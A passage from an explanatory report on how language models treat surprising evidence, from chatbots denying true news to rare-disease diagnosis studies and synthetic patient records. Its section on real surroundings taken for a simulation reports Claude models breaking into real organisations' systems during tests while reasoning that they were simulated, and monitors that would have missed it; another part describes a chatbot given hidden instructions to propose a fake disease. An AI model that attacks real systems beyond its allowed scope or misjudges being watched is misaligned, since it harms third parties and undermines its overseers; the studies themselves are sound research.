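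In 13 base models, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. The researchers then told assistants to treat a different year as the present. When asked, the assistants stated the new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time. A chatbot may therefore give today's date correctly and still write as though it were two years earlier. These were fairly small open models, and the researchers didn't test whether the mismatch leads models to deny recent news.

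Models are also unreliable about when their knowledge ends, so even a reply that mentions a cutoff may give the wrong date. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 put its cutoff at April 2024, while Anthropic gives January 2025. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, about two years too early.

### How much a question and a report should count

Bayes' rule shows how far ChatGPT's doubt was reasonable. In terms of odds, it is

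new odds = old odds × P(evidence | it happened) / P(evidence | it did not happen)

Suppose that, judging from text up to September 2024, the odds of such a capture were 1 to 1,000. Then a user asks why it happened. Some people ask such questions because they misread a headline or want to test the chatbot, but assume the question is 20 times as likely if the capture is real. The odds become 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2%. The system then searches and finds a report from a reliable news organisation. If such a report is 1,000 times as likely when the event is real, the odds rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

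All these figures are invented, and the starting odds matter a great deal:

| Starting odds | After the user's question | After one reliable report | After a second, independent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 17% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 2% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 0.02% | 17% | 99.5% |

Someone who had followed the blockade might start in the first row, but even in the last row, two independent reports are enough. Two newspapers that both quote Trump's announcement aren't independent. The Venezuelan government's response was much better confirmation, because it came from the other side. Photographs were weak evidence that morning. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that many of the images in circulation were fake, although the capture was real.

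With a probability of 2%, it was reasonable to doubt the claim before searching, but not to deny it flatly. A service that denies every claim with a 2% chance of being true will be wrong about one time in fifty, and it could have checked this one in seconds. A search that found nothing would have justified a much firmer answer. If a news search would miss an event this big only 1% of the time, an empty result divides the odds by about 100, to 1 in 5,000. Perplexity's reply implied that it had searched and found nothing when it cited the lack of credible reporting but, as Marcus points out, accurate reports already existed.

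The claim that Maduro was "still in power" needed its own evidence. If a president has a 1% chance of leaving office in any given month, for any reason, the chance that he has gone after 16 months is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. ChatGPT could have replied that its information ended in September 2024, that it knew of no such raid, and that it couldn't rule one out.

### When the evidence looks like a trick

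Search doesn't help if a model dismisses what it finds. In 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024, initially without internet access. When he showed it news articles and images from 2025, it called them fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologised once it could search for itself. This is one person's experience, but *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* also reports that the model frequently assumes it is in a test when it isn't.

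Bayes' rule explains why more articles didn't change the model's answer. If Karpathy were faking the date, he would produce exactly such articles, so they are about as likely in a fake 2025 as in a real one. The odds therefore stay roughly the same however many he shows. Search results are better evidence because they would be much harder for him to fake.

Rejecting a claim because it sounds implausible is sometimes correct. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models that researchers had trained on implausible new "facts", such as that Japan's official language is Swedish. When the models reasoned step by step, they sometimes recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to what they had learned earlier. That produces a better answer for anyone asking about the real Japan. The same habit would produce a false answer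 about Maduro, and the model can't distinguish the two cases by how odd the claim sounds.

A model can also give an outdated answer without treating the new information as a trick. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that retrieved both an outdated fact and its correction, and found that the outdated fact could still determine the answer. In that test, the outdated facts often matched general knowledge, while the corrections contradicted it. A search about Venezuela would have produced a similar mixture, with years of articles calling Maduro the president and only a few hours of articles reporting his capture.

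### How often models reject true reports

Few studies directly measure how often chatbots reject true but surprising events. The closest is *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026), which tested four models on ordinary news. Without search, the models labeled real articles as real or fake. GPT-5.2 labeled 12.1% of 379 hard-news articles and 20.9% of 1,421 entertainment articles as fake. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures were 7.4% and 17.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors.

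DeepSeek wasn't very good at telling real articles from fake ones, and caught only 51.3% of a separate set of fake entertainment articles. When Lai repeated the test on the 249 real entertainment articles that DeepSeek had called fake, it changed its answer on 94 of them. Lai read the explanations for 85 errors by the two more sceptical models, and in 35 of them the model had treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. ChatGPT similarly treated a claim it couldn't confirm as false. The errors by Lai's models are more understandable, because the test offered no "can't tell" option, although the models could give a low credibility score.

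Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots with search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best four scored above 90%. On the questions about the United States and Canada, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

Of the 1,497 errors, 71.5% occurred because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a source with different details. In another 123 (8.2%), the chatbot overrode the evidence it retrieved with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. That share was higher for Gemini 3 Pro, at 21.2% of its errors. The 123 cases make up about 1% of all 12,600 answers, so chatbots that searched seldom rejected what they found. The rate is likely higher for events like the raid, because most of these stories were probably much less surprising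 than the capture of a president, and each question assumed that its event had happened.

Making chatbots accept more of what users tell them would not solve the problem. When Suzgun and colleagues slipped false details into questions about real news, GPT-5 accepted them 64% of the time.

### Real surroundings taken for a simulation

Disbelief can do more damage when a model can take actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

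The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. In its written reasoning, the model kept calling its surroundings a simulation, and it often took signs of the real internet as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% of it as real in its reasoning.

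The model had good reason to start out believing strongly that it was in a simulation, since its instructions described one. But many weak signs can outweigh a strong starting belief. Suppose the odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would multiply the odds of the real internet by 3⁷, or 2,187, making it about twice as likely as a simulation. If the model instead treats every sign as something a good simulation would include, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation.

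Mistaken belief may not be the whole explanation. In July, Anthropic had said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. It now thinks this explanation relied too much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers replayed one moment with stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged this possibility 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but was about as likely to continue as before. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the system was real. Anthropic therefore describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

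In another case, an internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, though in most replays it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, so disbelief doesn't explain that case.

A search would probably have corrected ChatGPT's answer about Maduro, but Mythos 5 already had plenty of evidence. The separate copies did better when they were given that evidence without the history of the task, which suggests using a second model as a check. The second model would need to be given the evidence itself. Anthropic found that some of its new monitoring systems, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted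 its reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

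## Rare diseases and rarely prescribed drugs

Medicine is a good field for testing what models know about rare cases, because a genetic test or a biopsy often confirms the diagnosis in the end, though the doctor may wait months for it. Haichao Chen, Songchi Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, estimate that rare diseases affect 400 million people, nearly 6% of the world's population, and that patients wait 6.2 years on average for a confirmed diagnosis. There are thousands of these diseases, and most doctors never see most of them. A model trained on descriptions of them all could help if it can match those descriptions to a patient.

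### Patients on television and in hospital

Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) drew the test cases for *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* from *House M.D.*, a television series about a doctor who diagnoses baffling illnesses. They collected the plots of all 176 episodes from a fan website, had the models turn each plot into a case description, and asked for a single diagnosis. In one case, a 27-year-old man loses his voice and faints at his wedding. The correct diagnosis is Arnold-Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends down into the spinal canal.

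GPT-4o mini got 16.5% of the cases right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 33.0%, GPT-5 mini 36.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. They did better on familiar conditions in the series, such as meningitis and heart attacks, than on rare ones.

The scores are rough. Each model wrote its own case descriptions, so the four didn't take quite the same test. The models worked from episode summaries, which usually reveal the diagnosis, and could have left hints to it in the descriptions. A program marked the answers by comparing spelling and accepted words that were at least 80% alike. By that formula, hyperthyroidism (an overactive thyroid) and hypothyroidism (an underactive one) are 90% alike. A right answer could also fail if it used an older name for the disease.

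Another problem is contamination, which occurs when test material also appears in a model's training data. The series ended in 2012 and fans have discussed it online ever since, so a model could reproduce the diagnosis from an episode instead of reasoning from the symptoms. Gupta and colleagues did not test for this. Television writers also choose cases for drama, and nearly every patient has a single hidden illness that explains all the symptoms.

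In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of real, anonymised hospital records, and had a program search the doctors' notes for rare diseases. It found mentions in the notes of 223 patients. Four medical students checked whether the patients really had these diseases, and at least three had to agree. That left 145 patients with 120 different diseases between them. The program also listed about 128 symptoms and other findings per patient, many times more than earlier tests supplied.

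Five open models received these lists and named the ten most likely rare diseases for each. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first 20.3% of the time and included it in its top ten 40.1% of the time. A version of Llama with extra medical training included the right disease in its top ten only 26.3% of the time.

These patients are closer to the ones a hospital doctor meets, and a bare list of findings is hard to recognise from training text. But the label means only that the patient had the disease, which may not be why they came to hospital. If someone with a rare blood disorder came in with a broken hip, much of the list would concern the hip. The findings were taken from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so a list could also include results nobody had on the first day.

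The list format probably lowered the scores too. Haichao Chen and colleagues tested their own model, RaDaR, on full records from three hospitals and then on findings extracted from the same records. The right disease was among its first five suggestions in 66.9%, 72.6% and 84.1% of cases with the full text, but in only 35.1%, 28.6% and 55.6% with the extracted findings. The extraction had introduced errors and lost important details. The 40% in MIMIC-RD is therefore a result for modest open models given a list, and a leading model of late 2026 given the whole record might do much better.

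### A trial with 76 doctors

RaDaR is an open model with 32 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Its developers first tested it on the records of 113 patients whose rare diseases two Chinese hospitals had eventually confirmed. After each visit, RaDaR received the record as it then stood and listed up to ten possible diseases. The list included the right one before the doctors' first recorded suspicion in 61.1% of patients, at the same visit in 25.7%, and not at all in 13.3%. The average lead was 1.9 months.

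One patient had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit. The doctors considered it at the fourth, and a tissue sample later supported the diagnosis. Only some of the body's cells carry the mutation, so a blood test can easily miss it. RaDaR's suggestion could have led the doctors to test tissue sooner, but nobody in this exercise had to investigate the other diseases it listed.

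In January 2026 the developers recruited 84 doctors from 28 hospitals for a randomised trial. Each doctor diagnosed five cases from their own specialty, first without help and then with it. The control group could search the internet but not use language models. The other group could use the internet and RaDaR. The results exclude the eight doctors who didn't finish.

| | Internet only (40 doctors) | Internet and RaDaR (36 doctors) |
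|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points over searching alone (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). With RaDaR, a typical doctor got about two and a half of the five cases right instead of one and a half, in about the same time. The benefit did not clearly differ between junior and senior doctors.

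The last row of the table shows that doctors with RaDaR were much surer of their mistakes, though they made fewer. The percentages correspond to 60 confident errors in 180 cases with RaDaR, against 39 in 200 without it. Confident wrong diagnoses therefore rose from about 20% to 33% of all cases, even as the share of correct diagnoses rose. Those errors could be particularly harmful, because a doctor who feels sure has less reason to order another test. Haichao Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and want safeguards against overconfidence before anyone uses RaDaR in practice.

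The trial shows that the model can help doctors with written cases, but it would take a study in working clinics to show whether patients get better treatment. The control group couldn't use any language model, so the trial doesn't show whether RaDaR helps more than the chatbots many doctors already have. The cases came from private hospital records, which makes contamination less likely than with *House M.D.* But all 50 cases involved rare diseases, so the trial couldn't measure how often RaDaR would lead a doctor to suspect a rare disease in someone with an ordinary illness.

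### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a model names a certain disease for 90% of the patients who have it and for 5% of those who don't, and that 1 patient in 2,000 has it. Among 200,000 patients, 100 have the disease and the model names it for 90 of them. Another 199,900 don't have it, and the model names it for 9,995 of these. So it flags 10,085 people, of whom 90 are ill:

P(disease | named) = (0.9 × 0.0005) / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.9%

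The model catches nine out of ten patients who have the disease, but more than 99 out of 100 patients it flags don't have it. There are so many false alarms because patients without the disease far outnumber those with it.

A suggestion like this can still be useful. It raises the probability that the patient has the disease about eighteenfold, from 0.05% to 0.9%, which may justify a cheap and harmless next step if the disease is serious and treatable. For example, if a blood test detects 99% of true cases and is wrongly positive in 0.1% of other people, and its errors are independent of the model's, testing everyone flagged would find 89 of the 90 patients and produce about 10 false positives. A positive result would then be right about 90% of the time. The same suggestion would be a poor reason for a riskier next step, such as a brain biopsy.

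The value of the suggestion also depends on who the patient is before the model gives an answer. With the same error rates:

| Patients the model sees | Share who have the disease | Chance that a flagged patient has it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who visits a doctor | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9% |
| People with an unexplained set of symptoms | 1 in 100 | 15% |
| People a specialist already suspects | 1 in 10 | 67% |

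These shares are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to published results. In *RareLens*, Xi Chen, Hongru Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that screens patients for any rare disease at their first visit. It caught 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others. Of the patients it flagged, 81.8% had a rare disease.

But about 27% of the cases in their collection had a rare disease, compared with 3.5% to 5.9% of the population, according to the paper. If the system correctly flagged the same proportion of people with rare diseases in the population, and correctly cleared the same proportion of those without, only about 30% to 43% of the patients it flagged would have one. That would still be useful for deciding whom to refer to a specialist, though a clinic would have to plan for more than half of the referred patients not having a rare disease.

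### Twenty-seven diagnoses for one patient

RareLens puts each case to a panel of language models and trains another program to combine their answers. The models disagreed a great deal, together proposing an average of 26.7 different diseases for each patient at the first visit. The overlap between two models' top-five lists, measured as the number of shared diseases divided by the number of different diseases across both lists, averaged 0.18. Two lists would score 0.11 (1/9) if they shared one disease and 0.25 (2/8) if they shared two.

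A doctor could treat disagreement between models as a warning. If two models put different diseases first, at least one is wrong, unless the patient has both. But with nearly 27 candidates in an average case, a warning triggered by any disagreement would apply to almost everyone. To be useful, it would need a threshold for the amount of disagreement, and evidence that diagnoses above the threshold are wrong more often than those below. The main results for RareLens are about how much accuracy the system can gain by combining the answers, and don't address this question.

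RareLens, which combines several models, put the right disease first in 65.5% of cases using first-visit information, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model in the comparison. It also did better than simpler ways of combining models, such as averaging or voting, so the combining program had learned something about which models to trust and when.

Xi Chen and colleagues write that the advantage was greatest where the models' reasoning diverged most. Their evidence is that the screening system was right on 39% of the cases that at least ten models got wrong. Screening is a yes-or-no decision, however, so ten models that are all wrong have given the same answer. The result shows that the details behind a shared answer can contain useful information. It also shows that many models can agree on a wrong answer, so getting the same reply from three chatbots does not confirm it. The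 chatbots may have learned from much the same text.

The researchers also tested RareLens with 23 doctors on 1,287 outside cases, of which 371 were rare diseases. Working alone, the doctors recognised 36.9% of the rare cases as possibly rare. After they had seen RareLens's output, they recognised 56.9%, with hardly any change in false alarms. RareLens by itself recognised 78.4%. The doctors had given an answer before they saw the advice, and some evidently kept to it when they should have changed it.

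### A disease planted in the advice

Doctors can also accept too much of what a chatbot tells them. Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere tested this in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (a differential diagnosis is a list of diseases that could explain a patient's condition). According to Yamashita (2026) on the Japanese news site ITmedia, they gave a diagnostic chatbot hidden instructions to propose "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that doesn't exist, as the most likely diagnosis, and 41 doctors then used it to help interpret brain scans.

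Eighteen of the doctors, or 44%, put the invented disease on their own lists. Fifteen of these kept the correct diagnosis in first place and put neurocadmiumatosis second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for the diagnosis they ranked first. So most of them treated it as a possibility rather than the answer. They would probably have found out that it doesn't exist by looking it up before ordering any tests. Looking up a disease works less well when there are false papers about it, as with bixonimania.

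Experience made a large difference. Of the 26 doctors with no more than six months' training in neuroradiology, 18 accepted the disease, compared with none of the 15 with more training. The zero rate is uncertain because the group was so small. Even if 18% of experienced doctors would accept such a name, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 15 would.

Despite the planted error, the chatbot raised the doctors' accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease gained about as much as those who rejected it. *LLM Support in Brain MRI Shows an Expertise Paradox* summarises a related study, co-written by Le Guellec, in which less experienced readers of brain scans also gained most but still did worse than the neuroradiologists. The doctors with the most to gain from a model may therefore also be the least able to spot its inventions.

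An invented name may be unusually easy for an expert to catch, because the expert knows the names in the field. Wrong advice that uses only real categories lacks that clue. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggested rating was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Experience gave only partial protection. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

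Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the suggestions, so the effect on those who did may have been larger than the average effect.

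Citations help readers check a model's answers only if readers notice when the citations are wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 doctors who assess skin conditions, without telling them in advance that some of the model's answers or citations were incorrect. The result in its title fits the pattern in the RaDaR trial, where help improved the average answer but also made doctors surer of the wrong ones.

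### Inventing patients to train a model

Developers can also use a model's ability to invent on purpose. Programs that recommend drugs learn from past prescriptions, so they learn little about drugs that doctors seldom prescribe. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write extra patient records for such drugs. Each record lists a patient's diagnoses, procedures and medications. For every drug they did the following 30 times:

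1. They picked three patients at random who had never received the drug.
2. They gave GPT-4o the three records, along with the diagnoses, procedures and other drugs that go with this drug unusually often in real records.
3. GPT-4o chose the patient for whom the drug was most plausible.
4. It rewrote that patient's record as if a doctor had prescribed the drug, and changed the diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to fit.

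To find what goes with a drug in step 2, the researchers used relative risk:

relative risk = (share of admissions with the drug that include the item) / (share of admissions without the drug that include it)

If a diagnosis appears in 40 of 50 admissions with a drug and in 500 of 10,000 admissions without the drug, the relative risk is 0.80/0.05, or 16, so the diagnosis is a good candidate for the invented record. With a very rare drug, though, this ratio may be based on two or three patients. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely partly on GPT-4o to ignore associations that make no medical sense.

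They call the results counterfactual records, but these differ from the counterfactuals in Pearl's three steps, which change one thing and let only its effects follow. In one example, the original patient was a woman giving birth, and the added drug was a non-opioid painkiller. GPT-4o also added an abnormal fetal heart rate, an attempt to induce labour and a caesarean section. A painkiller doesn't cause a caesarean, but the model had worked backwards from the drug to a patient who would plausibly need it. Such records are useful for training a program that predicts prescriptions, but they don't show what the drug would have done to the original patient.

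The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the real and invented records together. They tested it on real patients from MIMIC-III, an older collection of intensive-care records, whose data they had kept out of training. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of recommended drugs that doctors had in fact prescribed) and recall (the share of prescribed drugs that the model recommended):

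F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the rarest quarter of drugs, the new system scored 20.6 out of 100, a 31% improvement on the low score of 15.8 from the best of 14 other methods. If precision and recall were equal, about one in five of the new system's recommendations would match a real prescription. For the most common drugs, the improvement was under 1%.

The invented records produced only part of this gain. The system also learned from GPT-4o's summaries of patients' records, so the researchers tested the two separately.

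| Training | F1 on the rarest drugs |
|---|---|
| Neither ingredient | 15.4 |
| Invented records only | 18.2 |
| Summaries only | 19.1 |
| Both | 20.6 |

Invented records added 2.8 points by themselves but only 1.5 points once the model had the summaries. Across three runs of each version, the standard deviation was 1.5 points for the full system and 2.4 for the one with summaries only. So the records probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

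RaDaR's developers used more invented cases and tied them more closely to medical knowledge. Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases, lists the features of each disease and roughly how often each feature occurs. A program picked features for each invented patient according to these frequencies, added a few misleading ones from similar diseases, and left some out. GPT-4o then wrote the case without being given the disease's name, so that it wouldn't reproduce a textbook description. In a second round, it was given the name and corrected anything that didn't fit.

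In tests with a smaller model, adding these cases helped most for diseases with no real cases in the training data, raising accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. A model trained only on invented cases did about as well on real published cases as one trained only on real cases (39.1% and 37.6%). GPT-4o had varied how the patients were presented, but most of the facts came from the database. Because the method depends on the database, Haichao Chen and colleagues had to leave out nearly 2,000 rare diseases whose features nobody has recorded well enough.

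### Why a realistic record can still be wrong

Kang and colleagues also ran a blind test in which evaluators sorted a mix of 50 original and 50 invented records. A licensed human expert was right 45% of the time, and six OpenAI models were right between 50% and 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that the invented records are medically plausible enough to be hard to tell from real ones.

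The human result comes from one expert and 100 records, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. It suggests that the expert couldn't easily tell real records from generated ones. But the expert was asked whether each record came from the hospital or from GPT-4o, not whether its contents were medically right. Real records contain odd combinations, missing diagnoses and mistakes, so an expert can't reject a record just because something in it looks wrong.

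Doctors can also mistake invented images for real ones. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des radios générées par IA bien difficiles à repérer* reports an international study in which only 41% of radiologists spontaneously identified AI-made X-rays among real ones. After the researchers told them to expect fakes, they sorted 70% to 75% of the images correctly. An X-ray that passes as real has the right texture and anatomy, but it may not show what the stated disease would look like in a patient.

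Some errors also can't be seen in any single record. Suppose GPT-4o gave kidney failure to nearly every invented patient on a certain drug, when only a tenth of real patients on it have kidney failure. An expert who read the records one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each describes a patient who could exist. But a training set also implies how common such patients are, so a program trained on these records would learn to withhold the drug from people with healthy kidneys.

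Results on real held-out patients are stronger evidence because errors of this kind would lower the program's score. If the invented records taught it a false link between the drug and kidney failure, it would miss real patients who had received the drug but didn't have kidney failure. The comparison is also between the same program with and without the invented records. Even if some of the test material had leaked into the underlying model's training, both versions would have benefited, so the leak couldn't easily explain the difference between them.

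The held-out test counts a recommendation as correct when it matches what a doctor prescribed. If the doctors at that hospital overlooked a rare drug that would have helped, a program that recommended it would lose points. The test can't show whether the patients would have recovered sooner with different drugs, and no hospital record contains that answer for an individual patient.
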